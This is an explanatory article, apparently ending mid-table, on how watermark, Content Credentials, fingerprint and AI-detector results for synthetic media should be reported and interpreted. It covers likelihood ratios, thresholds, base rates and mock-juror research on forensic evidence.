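# Graded provenance signals and how courts, platforms and the public interpret uncertainty

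## What provenance checks report and how a score becomes a verdict

The provenance of digital media is where a text, image or recording came from and what has happened to it since. Generative AI has made convincing synthetic media cheap to produce, and companies and standards bodies have responded with several automated ways to check provenance. Some rely on a mark or signed record that a camera or AI system leaves when it creates the content. Others examine the finished item for traces of how it was made. A provenance signal is any machine-readable indication of where content came from or how someone made or edited it. A tool can report a signal as a binary verdict, such as "watermark detected", or as a graded signal, which may be a number, a phrase from a fixed scale or one of several confidence levels.

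Judges, content moderators and ordinary viewers act on a tool's result in whatever form they receive it. Few studies have directly compared graded results with yes-or-no answers, and it remains unclear which leads to better decisions. Engineers measure how often detectors err but seldom study what people do with the output, so their work doesn't settle the question, though it does show what the output can legitimately mean.

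### Four sources of a signal

A watermark is a hidden statistical or perceptual pattern that a system places in the content it makes. Because the pattern is in the pixels of an image, the frequencies of a recording or the word choices of a text, it can survive a screenshot that would discard attached data. A detected watermark indicates that the item passed through a system that uses it, but not how much of the item the system made. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a SynthID watermark means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the image or video.

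A missing mark indicates much less than a detected one. Google opened a public SynthID checker in October 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, lists reasons it can miss an AI-made file. The checker covers only Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, the file may predate its maker's adoption of the mark, and heavy editing may have removed the mark. In the week after OpenAI launched its GPT-Image-2 model, when the marks were only starting to appear, *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) found SynthID in 36 of 200 AI-generated images and in none of 200 others. Reading a missing mark as "not AI" would have misclassified 164 of the AI-generated images. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but a sample of 200 cannot rule out a false alarm rate of about 1%.

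Content Credentials use a signed record instead of a hidden signal. A camera, an editing program or an AI service writes a record of how the file was made, called a manifest, and signs it cryptographically. The manifest follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google and Microsoft. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft technical report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how a validator checks a manifest. The validator looks for a signed manifest in the file and confirms that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted signers. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compares it with the hash in the manifest. If all these checks pass, the file is exactly what the signer signed.

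The signer's claims may still be false. Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, points out that anyone can photograph an AI-generated picture with a credentialed camera and get a valid record of a camera capture. The record is also easy to lose, since a screenshot drops it and some platforms strip it on upload. A watermark can help by carrying an identifier that links to a stored copy of the record.

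Fingerprinting does not require anything to be added to the file. Software computes a compact code from the content and looks for it in a database of known items, which is how platforms find known abuse imagery and copyrighted video. The codes tolerate small changes, so a picture still matches after someone converts or compresses it. Because of this tolerance, two different pictures can share a code, and a small edit that changes a picture's meaning may leave its code unchanged. A match shows that the content resembles an item in the database, and Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the match.

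An AI detector is a classifier that infers AI generation from the content itself, without relying on an added mark. It is often the only option when someone uses an open-source model maliciously, because the output carries no watermark or manifest. Young and colleagues speculate that good proprietary detectors reach about 95% accuracy on media from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, and they cite research that puts the precision of off-the-shelf image detectors below 70%. Detectors also disagree with one another. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* compared five and found that the most similar pair had a correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Requiring two detectors to agree cut the number of false alarms per correct detection from 0.22 to 0.02. A single detector with a stricter threshold might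 do as well, but the study left that comparison for future work.

Detecting AI content and establishing its provenance are separate tasks. In *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its image watermark, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) argue that even a reliable AI detector would usually not reveal which system made an image or for whom.

None of these methods shows that content is true. A photograph from one war, reposted with a caption about another, can pass every check. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, warns that measures meant to protect viewers can make such an item falsely seem legitimate. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe, told the Reuters Institute that Content Credentials are "not a way to detect the truth".

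### How a text watermark yields a score

Text watermarks show most clearly how provenance scores come to be graded, because the arithmetic is public. The best-known scheme, presented in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), builds on how a language model writes. The model produces one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities over a vocabulary of 50,000 or more.

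The method acts just before the model draws each token. The system hashes the preceding token and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The system then adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for every green token. The bonus makes the model more likely to choose a green token when many words would fit. When only one word fits, as "Obama" does after "Barack", the bonus changes almost nothing and the quality of the text does not suffer.

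Detection does not require the language model. Anyone who has the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the green list at each position and count the tokens that fall in it. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will land on green about as often as chance predicts. The score measures how far the count exceeds that expectation:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, which is also the share of tokens expected to be green by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Researchers still use the scheme as a test case. For example, *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) applies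 the same count and standardisation.

If γ is 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens will contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the detector counts 75, that is 25 more than expected, and z is about 4.1. A 24-token passage with 9 green tokens has the same green share, 37.5%, but the expected count is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2, so z is only about 1.4. Roughly one in eight unmarked passages of that length would contain at least 9 green tokens by chance.

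Length therefore limits what any display can reliably convey about a short text. If 37.5% of its tokens are green, a passage needs 192 tokens to reach a z of 4. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice on marking AI-generated content has a cut-off close to that figure. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Code calls for a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens and exempts very short text. The final version dates from June 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). A stronger mark needs fewer tokens. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens when 9 would be expected by chance, and the probability of that happening by luck was about 6 in 100 trillion.

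### The threshold and its two errors

A score becomes a binary verdict once someone chooses a threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a z of 4. With γ at 0.25, that rule sorts texts as follows:

| Tokens | Green tokens expected | Green tokens counted | z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 74 | 3.9 | Not detected |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 4.1 | Detected |
| 200 | 50 | 140 | 14.7 | Detected |
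| 24 | 6 | 9 | 1.4 | Not detected |

The texts in the top two rows differ by one green token but receive opposite verdicts. The texts with 75 and 140 green tokens receive the same verdict, although the evidence for a watermark is overwhelmingly stronger in the text with 140. This loss of information is the main technical argument for reporting degrees of evidence.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked items that the test flags, and the missed-detection rate is the share of watermarked items that it fails to flag. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more misses. At a z of 4, the theoretical false positive rate is 3 in 100,000. To measure misses, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 watermarked texts of 200 tokens each, with half the vocabulary on the green list, and detected 98.4% of them. The misses came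 mostly from predictable text, where the bonus given to green-list tokens has little effect on the model's word choice. Typical misses were passages that the model had memorised from human writing. When the researchers excluded the quarter of texts with the least freedom in word choice, they detected all 375 that remained.

In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran detectors on 100,000 unmarked Wikipedia texts with ten secret keys, a million tests for each configuration, and found many more false positives than the formula predicts. This is partly because z relies on the normal curve, which fits short texts badly. For the passage with 9 green tokens out of 24, the normal curve gives an 8% probability of getting at least that many by chance, while an exact binomial calculation gives 12%.

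Repetition distorts the score more, because the same preceding words always produce the same green list, so a phrase that happens to be green counts again each time it recurs. One ordinary Wikipedia entry on a genus of insects, full of repeated line breaks, had a p-value of 10⁻²¹. A p-value is the probability of a score at least that high when no watermark is present. A graded report would have presented that entry as watermarked beyond doubt, and a binary one would have flagged it too, because neither format corrects a wrong model of chance. Fernandez and colleagues made theory match observation, for all but the simplest key setting, by using the exact binomial test and scoring each repeated sequence only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that even the binomial test is strictly valid only if the system assigns each word to the green list independently of the others.

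Strict control of false alarms makes a test miss more watermarked texts. Fernandez and colleagues set their corrected test to allow one false positive in 100,000. In one setting, with a watermark of moderate strength, they detected 41% of the watermarked texts, and 5% after replacing 30% of the tokens at random. A stronger watermark raised those figures to 88% and 58%, but moved the text somewhat further from what the model would otherwise have written.

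Image watermark detectors also compare a score with a threshold to reach a verdict, but a neural network produces the score instead of a count. Gowal and colleagues describe a decoder that scores each image and a threshold that the developers set after training to hit a target false positive rate. They use one threshold for every kind of editing, since a deployed detector must work with a single setting, and they criticise earlier evaluations that adjusted it from case to case. Rijo notes that in Google's own tests, a version of the watermark for partner companies was detected 99.72% of the time under the hardest edits, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Google has published no such rates for the public checker.

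That checker returns one of two results, "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". Google DeepMind promised three confidence levels on an earlier page. The decoder's score is graded either way, and designers choose how many possible answers to show. Gowal and colleagues include when a system should abstain among the decisions to make in deployment. Abstaining would let even a yes-or-no tool withhold a verdict on a borderline score.

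### What a percentage can mean

Some tools print a percentage, and the same figure can stand for different quantities. A watermark's z-score or p-value measures the strength of the evidence, or how unlikely the count would be by chance. The probability that a flagged text is machine-made also depends on the base rate, which is how common such text is among the items tested, and on the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the result under each hypothesis. A p-value of 0.00003 therefore does not mean that the text is 99.997% likely to be machine-made.

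Other tools do report a probability of AI origin. *How should we interpret results?*, a help page by Hsieh for the detection company Reality Defender, explains that a score of 80% is the likelihood that an item includes some generated material, not the share of the content that AI generated. A reader can take such a number at face value only if the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the items it scores at 80% contain generated material.

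The text detector Pangram reports what percentage of a text it classes as AI-generated or human-written, and gives a separate confidence rating. The Reuters Institute tested it on a short answer written entirely by ChatGPT and published a screenshot of the result, which was "100% AI generated" with low confidence. Pangram had classed the whole passage as AI text, and low confidence is reasonable for such a short sample. A reader who took "100%" to mean certainty would have reached the right conclusion by luck. The opening of an article by Adami was classed as 100% human-written with high confidence, so the same percentage came with a much higher confidence rating.

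Advertised accuracy is easy to confuse with all of these. Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy, which describes its record over many texts, not any particular one. The figure also depends heavily on which texts are tested. Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator designed 588 AI-written samples around the tool's weaknesses, such as rhyme and archaic language, and the Reuters Institute reports that Pangram labelled 86% of them human. Mantzarlis considers the tool fairly solid for estimating how much of a large archive is AI-written, but worries about its use against individual writers.

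With Content Credentials, confidence can also refer to the security of the device or service that signed the manifest. A cloud service signs in an environment that its operators guard, whereas the owner of a personal computer can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Young and colleagues explain that version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets a signing certificate reflect this difference. A high security level means that tampering with the signing process would have been hard. It is not an estimate of whether AI made the picture, and a very securely signed manifest may well contain a record that AI made all of it.

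### Three positions on what to show

Misreadings matter more when someone can benefit from doubt. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake. Provenance tools can increase it, for example when someone makes a trivial AI edit to a real photograph and then cites the resulting AI label as evidence that the photograph is fake. They can also reduce it by confirming a signed original.

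One position, which the first draft of the EU Code leaned towards, is that everyone should see how strong the evidence is. According to Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content*, under the draft, AI providers were expected to offer a free checking tool that returned confidence scores. The argument for this, given in the table above, is that a verdict hides whether the evidence barely cleared the threshold or cleared it many times over. Security engineers object that an attacker who can see an AI detector's score can alter a fake in small steps and check whether the score falls, whereas a bare "real" or "fake" reveals much less. For that reason, Young and colleagues advise companies to withhold confidence scores even from the trusted partners who use their AI detectors.

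The same Microsoft report is the main source for a more restrictive position, that the public should see only high-confidence results while forensic specialists keep access to the weaker signals. This protects viewers from reading too much into a doubtful match. But the public tool would have nothing to display for authentic material that has no signature, such as footage of an atrocity filmed on an ordinary phone.

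Others would replace the score with a description of how the content was made, including which camera or program was used, what edits were made, and whether and where in the frame AI was used. The Reuters Institute compares Content Credentials, which work this way, to a nutrition label. A description avoids confusion between different kinds of percentage and lets viewers judge whether an edit was cosmetic or changed the meaning. But it takes more effort to interpret than a verdict, and it is available only when a record exists and has survived, which is still relatively rare for images online.

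## What probability theory says a graded result is worth

Someone who knows how often a provenance test errs and how common the property it tests for is can use Bayes' rule to calculate exactly how far a result should shift their belief. The same arithmetic shows why grading results can help and when extra detail does harm.

### From a hit to a probability

Let H be the hypothesis that an item carries a watermark, and E the result that a detector returns. Bayes' rule states that

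P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

where P(H) is the probability of H before the test and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. The same equation holds for the rival hypothesis, "not H". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The prior odds express the base rate. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x/(1 + x). The likelihood ratio depends only on how the detector behaves on marked and unmarked items, so a toolmaker can report it without knowing the base rate among a particular user's items.

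A detector that catches 90% of marked items and wrongly flags 1% of the others has a likelihood ratio of 90 for a hit. If 1% of items carry the mark, the posterior odds that a flagged item is marked are 90 to 99, a probability of about 48%. Among 10,000 items, the detector flags 90 of the 100 marked ones and 99 of the 9,900 others, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. If half of all items carry the mark, the probability that a flagged item is marked is about 99%.

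The false positive rate matters more here than the catch rate. In *Who Wrote This?* (2026), Schnell considers an AI-text detector that catches 95% of AI essays but also flags 5% of human ones. It catches more than the detector with the 90% catch rate, but its ratio of catches to false positives is only 19 (95% divided by 5%). A flagged essay therefore has a 16% chance of being AI-generated when 1% of all essays are, and a 95% chance when half are.

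Real base rates vary by place and date. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages and estimated that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. For pages from before 2022, the study assumed a base rate near zero and counted every flag as an error. An openly available Pangram model flagged 1,593 of 20,100 such pages, and the company's commercial detector flagged none of those 1,593. With a base rate near zero, a flag on a page from 2020 is almost worthless as evidence of AI text, even if the same flag would be fair evidence on a page from 2026.

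The percentage a tool reports depends on the base rate in its calibration data. Schnell points out that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI essays may not be calibrated for a classroom where AI essays are rare. If such a detector reports 98%, the even prior odds imply a likelihood ratio of 49. In a class where 1% of essays are AI-generated, the same evidence supports a probability of only 33%.

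### When only some AI content carries the mark

A hit is evidence that an item carries the mark, but the user often wants to know whether AI made the item. These are the same question only if every AI-made item carries the mark. If 30% of AI-made items carry it and no other items do, the detector that flags 90% of marked items and 1% of unmarked ones will flag 27.7% of AI-made items (90% of the marked ones and 1% of the rest). It still flags 1% of items that AI did not make, so the likelihood ratio for "made by AI" is about 28, compared with 90 for "carries the mark".

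Partial coverage weakens a miss much more. With full coverage, the absence of a hit divides the odds of AI origin by about 10. With 30% coverage it multiplies them by 0.73, which is a small change. The probabilities that AI made the item come out as follows:

| Share of items made by AI | Hit, all AI items marked | No hit, all AI items marked | Hit, 30% marked | No hit, 30% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
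| 1% | 48% | 0.1% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 24% | 97% | 3% | 90% | 19% |
| 50% | 99% | 9% | 97% | 42% |

If a tool prints only "not detected", its user can't tell whether the probability has dropped from 50% to 9% or to 42%.

### Getting a likelihood ratio from a score

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that watermark detectors usually return a p-value. A p-value is the probability of getting evidence at least this strong if the content is unmarked. A likelihood ratio also requires the probability of the evidence if the content is marked, which depends on the strength of the mark.

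In the green-list scheme, a borderline text might have 75 green tokens out of 200, where chance would give 50. That count is about 2,000 times more probable under a weak mark that raises the green share to 37.5% than under no mark. But a strong mark might make 70% of tokens green. A count of 75 would be far less probable in that text than in unmarked text, so it would be evidence against a strong, intact mark. The same score can therefore give very different likelihood ratios, depending on what the analyst assumes about the watermark and later editing.

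*Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (Ma, 2026) studies a different watermarking scheme and handles this uncertainty by averaging over many possible strengths of the mark. The resulting ratio has an average value of 1 on unmarked text, so it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 on such text, even if someone checks it after every token and stops at the most favourable moment. This guarantee holds even if the guess about the mark's strength is wrong, but not if the model of unmarked text is wrong. Repeated phrases can make that model wrong here, as they did for the green-list score.

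### What a missing credential means

Suppose a share a of genuine photographs still carry valid Content Credentials when a viewer receives them, and no fabricated ones do. A credential is missing from every fabricated photograph and from a share 1 − a of genuine ones. The likelihood ratio for fabrication is therefore

1 / (1 − a)

At a = 5%, a missing credential multiplies the odds of fabrication by 1.05, which a viewer can safely ignore. At 50% it doubles them, and at 90% it multiplies them by 10. Even then, fabrication may be unlikely. If 1% of photographs are fabricated, a factor of 10 raises the probability to about 9%.

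The value of a depends on both how often cameras attach credentials and how often those credentials survive. If 90% of cameras attached credentials but platforms stripped 80% of them, a would be 18%, and a missing credential would multiply the odds of fabrication by only 1.2. The value also depends on who supposedly took the picture. For a news agency that signs every photograph and delivers it directly, a might be 99%, and a missing credential would multiply the odds by 100. For a bystander with an old phone, a is zero, so a missing credential doesn't change the odds. Using an average over all photographs would give the wrong result in both cases.

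Some fakes may carry valid credentials, for instance because someone photographed a generated picture with a credentialed camera. If a share b of fakes do, the ratio for a missing credential becomes (1 − b)/(1 − a). With a at 90% and b at 20%, it is 8 instead of 10. The effect is larger for a valid credential, which rules out fabrication when b is zero but only divides the odds of fabrication by 4.5 when b is 20%.

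"No credential" can also cover several states. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a signal that nobody issued from one that was lost in circulation and one that is present but no longer valid. They argue that merging these states creates false suspicion and gives evaders an easy excuse. A broken signature provides more information than a missing one, and a display with separate messages for the two would preserve that information.

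### From a probability to an action

A probability doesn't by itself tell anyone what to do. Let p be the probability that an item is fabricated, C_FP the cost of wrongly flagging a genuine item, and C_FN the cost of missing a fabricated one. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

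Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives this threshold from it. The cut-off is 50% if a false accusation and a miss do equal harm, 91% if the false accusation does ten times as much harm, and 9% if the miss does. The harm may also differ from item to item, since wrongly labelling a holiday photo does less damage than wrongly labelling a record of a war crime.

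Ma gives the equivalent rule for likelihood ratios, which is to flag an item when its ratio exceeds (C_FP / C_FN) times the prior odds against the property. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative and the base rate is 1%, the required ratio is 990, so a hit with a ratio of 90 is far below the threshold. At a base rate of 50%, the required ratio is 10, and the same hit is well above it.

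Jia and colleagues recommend that platforms require stronger evidence for actions with more serious consequences. A sensitive detector may be enough to queue an item for internal review. A public label or a loss of advertising income needs stronger corroboration, and naming the person responsible needs the strongest.

### What a threshold throws away

Choosing their own cut-offs is of little use to users if the tool has already applied one. Suppose the detector that flags 90% of marked items and 1% of unmarked ones grades its hits as strong or weak. Strong hits occur on 70% of marked items and 0.1% of unmarked ones, while weak hits occur on 20% and 0.9%. The likelihood ratio is 700 for a strong hit and about 22 for a weak one. If 1% of all items are marked, the probability that an item is marked is 88% after a strong hit and 18% after a weak one. A user who sees only "detected" must assign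 48% to both.

Three users who assign different losses to the two kinds of error should respond differently. In the next table, 100 of 10,000 items carry the mark, each user's less serious kind of error counts as one unit of loss, and each user wants the lowest total loss.

| Policy | Marked items missed | Unmarked items flagged | Total, equal costs | Total, misses cost ten times as much | Total, false flags cost ten times as much |
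|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all hits | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Act on strong hits only | 30 | 9.9 | 40 | 310 | 129 |
| Act on every hit | 10 | 99 | 109 | 199 | 1,000 |

The user who considers misses and false accusations equally bad should act on strong hits only. A reviewer who fears misses should act on every hit, and someone who fears false accusations should act on none without further evidence. A binary tool with a strict threshold would be enough for the first user, but it would raise the reviewer's loss from 199 units to 310. Grading helps here because it lets one tool serve people with different stakes.

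An ideal user is never worse off with a graded result than with a binary verdict, because they can always reduce the grades to that verdict. A user given only the verdict cannot recover the grades. Schnell similarly points out that a cruder evidence score can lose some of the separation between human and AI text but cannot create any.

Forensic scientists have argued over this for years in relation to physical traces. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (2025), Morrison, Bali and colleagues criticise declaring a "match" whenever two items are similar enough, because doing so wastes data and produces a "cliff-edge effect", in which a tiny difference in similarity reverses the conclusion. The evidential weight of a match also depends on where the examiner sets the threshold. In *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023), Thompson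 shows that small shifts in that threshold can drastically change error rates and therefore the risk of convicting an innocent person. In the two-grade example, lowering the threshold from strong hits to all hits cuts the value of "detected" from 700 to 90, but a reader who sees only that word can't tell which threshold was used.

Data from deployed AI detectors confirm that grades can differ greatly in weight. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release, so practically every flag was false. GPTZero produced very few false positives when the researchers counted only its confident "AI" labels. Also counting lower-confidence and "mixed" labels raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

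Verbal scales are a compromise between numbers and verdicts, but like verdicts, they change abruptly at a cutoff. On one scale that Morrison and colleagues reproduce, ratios from 10 up to 100 count as "moderate support" and ratios from 100 up to 1,000 as "moderately strong support". Hits with ratios of 28 and 90 get the same phrase, while a hit with a ratio of 101 gets a stronger one. The boundaries are arbitrary and differ between scales.

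### Combining several signals

Graded signals can be combined in a way that verdicts cannot. If two signals are independent given the truth, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two results with a ratio of 8 each give a combined ratio of 64. If each tool reports a detection only above 10, the user sees "not detected" twice and may draw the opposite conclusion.

Even a simple count of agreeing detectors is a useful grade. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* ran three open-source classifiers on 2,000 AI-generated images and 2,000 others. Its published totals yield these ratios:

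| Classifiers that flagged the image | AI-generated images | Other images | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 1,586 | 0.05 |
| One | 525 | 381 | 1.4 |
| Two | 1,259 | 33 | 38 |
| Three | 130 | 0 | Not measurable |

A flag from only one classifier was almost worthless as evidence, while agreement between two was substantial evidence. The bottom row still doesn't establish certainty, because zero false alarms in 2,000 images is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.18%, which would put the ratio as low as 36.

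The same data show that multiplying ratios can overstate the evidence. The two classifiers that caught the most AI images had ratios of about 5 and 14, whose product is 73. When at least two classifiers agreed, nearly always these two, the observed ratio was only 42. The two made the same mistakes more often than independent classifiers would, so multiplying their ratios counted some of the evidence twice.

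Independence has to hold separately for each hypothesis. Visokay and colleagues checked it on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. The open Pangram model and Binoculars, a detector of a different design, both flagged 5,278 of them, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But on AI-generated text, their misses were moderately correlated. The misses of the open and commercial Pangram detectors overlapped much more. On one benchmark, the commercial version missed 36% of the AI texts that the open version missed, but only 4% of those the open version caught. The researchers therefore left the commercial version out of their model.

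Watermarks and manifests can share weaknesses too. Jia and colleagues observe that a watermark and a manifest from one company may depend on the same accounts and keys, and they recommend assessing such signals as a group rather than as independent evidence. Showing three separate high scores from one provider could therefore mislead people more than showing a single verdict would.

### When a simpler message does better

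The argument that finer reports never hurt assumes that users know what probability each grade implies, which requires calibration. *To do or not to do* (2021) makes calibration a condition of the error-cost rule, which does not work with scores that only rank items by how suspicious they are.

Advertised error rates can be badly wrong in use. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested ten watermark detectors set to a false positive rate of 1%. One reason the actual rate can differ is that many guarantees hold only on average over all the secret keys a provider might draw, while the provider uses one key for everything. If nine keys in ten never flag human text and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a provider who draws the tenth key has a detector with a likelihood ratio of 9 instead of 90.

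Unfamiliar content caused larger failures. Dao and colleagues tuned the published SynthID text detector that they believe Google uses on ordinary web text, then ran it on unmarked Python code. All 1,000 keys exceeded the intended false-positive rate, and the average key flagged more than a third of the code. At that average rate, a detector that catches 90% of marked content would have a likelihood ratio below 2.7. If 1% of the content were marked, a flagged item would have less than a 3% chance of being marked, instead of 48%.

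An AI detector's false positive rate can change with the kind of text it checks, which changes how likely a flagged page is to contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram model to a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text, but on real pages from before 2022 the rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones. If the model catches 72% of AI text, as it did on one English benchmark, and 24% of pages contain such text, the 1% rate implies that a flagged page has a 96% chance of containing AI text. With the rates found on real pages, the chance is 83% for English-only pages and 44% for bilingual ones. False positive rates can also depend on the writer. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English exam essays by non-native speakers. Schnell also cites a later study that built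 detectors for one standardised exam and found no such bias.

These failures are a reason to report less precision than the score appears to contain. They aren't a reason to prefer binary verdicts, which are also wrong when based on a faulty false positive rate. Dao and colleagues propose a much stricter threshold, 0.0025% for a target of 1%. With it, no key exceeded the tolerated rate in their tests of detectors with a theoretical p-value. Missed detections on long texts rose by between almost nothing and ten percentage points, depending on the scheme, and by more on short texts. The method doesn't work for detectors tuned on sample data, like the SynthID one that failed on code.

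Even if the scores are perfect, a reader who misreads them can also do worse with grades than with a binary verdict. In the two-grade example, a reader who weighs both kinds of error equally but treats a weak hit as proof ends up with a total of 109. Reading the grades correctly, or seeing only a strict binary verdict, would have given 40. The reviewer who fears misses still benefits from seeing both grades. This supports giving trained reviewers more detail than the public, but only if the public does misread weak results.

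Interested parties can mislead by choosing which results to quote. Someone who runs a genuine recording through 20 independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, has an 18% chance of finding at least one that flags it. If the person reports only that hit, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 5.5, however good the detectors are at catching fakes. Selective reporting works with verdicts as well as graded scores, and a duty to disclose every test would counter it in both cases. But a grade can also be quoted selectively on its own. An opponent of a genuine recording can dwell on a 3% chance of fabrication and omit the 97% chance that it is genuine. A verdict prevents this, but it also prevents honest critics from showing that a result was borderline.

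Adversaries also change the error rates, lowering the catch rate by removing marks from AI content and raising the false positive rate by planting them in genuine content. If someone planted the mark in 5% of genuine items, the detector with the 90% catch rate would flag about 5.5% of genuine items instead of 1%, and its ratio for AI origin would fall from 90 to about 17, even if all AI content carried the mark. A ratio measured on ordinary files is therefore least reliable for files that someone had a motive to alter. Visible scores make the problem worse, as Microsoft's engineers objected.

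### The reader's own likelihood ratio

Probability theory gives the value of a report to someone who reasons correctly from it, but it doesn't show how close jurors, moderators or people scrolling through a feed come to that ideal. Experimenters can measure the gap by asking for a person's odds before and after the result and dividing the second figure by the first. Morrison and colleagues call this quotient the effective likelihood ratio.

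With a base rate of 1%, the hit with a likelihood ratio of 90 should move a reader from 1% to about 48%. A reader who confuses the 1% false positive rate with a 1% chance of error moves to 99%, which would require a ratio of about 9,800. A reader who distrusts the tool and stays at 1% is treating the ratio as 1. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that had presented people with numerical likelihood ratios and concluded that the research could not yet identify the best way to present them.

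## Mock-juror experiments on graded forensic evidence

Psychologists were testing how lay people respond to statistics about DNA and other physical traces decades before AI watermarks existed. In a mock-juror experiment, volunteers read or watch an invented trial, give a verdict and usually estimate how likely the defendant is to be guilty. The researchers vary how a forensic expert words a finding and keep the rest of the case the same. Some of the experiments below compared an unqualified "match" with a number, which is close to the choice between a binary and a graded provenance result, but none used a watermark or Content Credentials.

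### From "match" to a likelihood ratio

Fingerprint examiners traditionally report that the same finger made two prints, that different fingers did, or that the comparison was inconclusive. Examiners of fingerprints, footwear marks, toolmarks and handwriting are now changing the wording of their conclusions, as Thompson, Vuille and colleagues (2018) explained to judges and lawyers. Thompson and Newman (2015) set out the logical objection to the old wording in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*. An examiner can see that two prints share features and may be able to estimate how rare those features are, but the probability that the defendant left the print also depends on the other evidence, which the jury has to weigh.

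An expert who reports a likelihood ratio states how many times more probable the observed features are if the defendant left the print than if someone else did. Under Bayes' rule, the judge or jury would multiply their own prior odds by that figure to get the odds that the defendant left it. Courts can hear such testimony without doing any calculation, and *Forensic Statistics and Justice* (2014) sharply distinguishes accepting likelihood ratios as evidence from adopting Bayes' rule to reach a verdict. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) leaves aside the harder question of how a jury should combine ratios from several experts.

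For a clean DNA profile, the likelihood ratio is the inverse of the random match probability, the chance that a randomly chosen person would have the same profile. If one person in 1,000 has it, the ratio is 1,000. Most other traces vary even when they come from the same source, so the expert also needs to know how probable the observed similarity would be if the defendant were the source. A watermark's p-value is not a likelihood ratio because it doesn't include the corresponding probability, which is how likely the result would be if the text were watermarked.

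A very large likelihood ratio can mislead if it accounts only for the chance of a coincidental match. In 2011, a British laboratory reported that DNA from a rape in Manchester matched Adam Scott, whose phone records showed he was in Plymouth, more than 300 kilometres away. Scott spent five months in custody before an investigation found that the laboratory had contaminated the crime-scene sample with his DNA from an unrelated case. *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022) cites this case in arguing that jurors need to know about human error. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every 1,000 comparisons between different people, the likelihood ratio for a reported match is at most 1,000, even if only one person in a million has the profile.

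The figure may also rest on little data. Some guidelines let examiners assign a ratio from experience, and Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners misjudged the frequency of particular features by an average of 20 percentage points. *Forensic Statistics and Justice* accepts that courts should be wary of the "false air of authority" that numbers can have.

### Verbal scales

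Many forensic organisations translate the ratio into a phrase, either beside the number or instead of it. Morrison and colleagues give two versions based on a 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes:

| Likelihood ratio | Phrase about support | Phrase about probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | No support for either hypothesis | Approximately equally probable |
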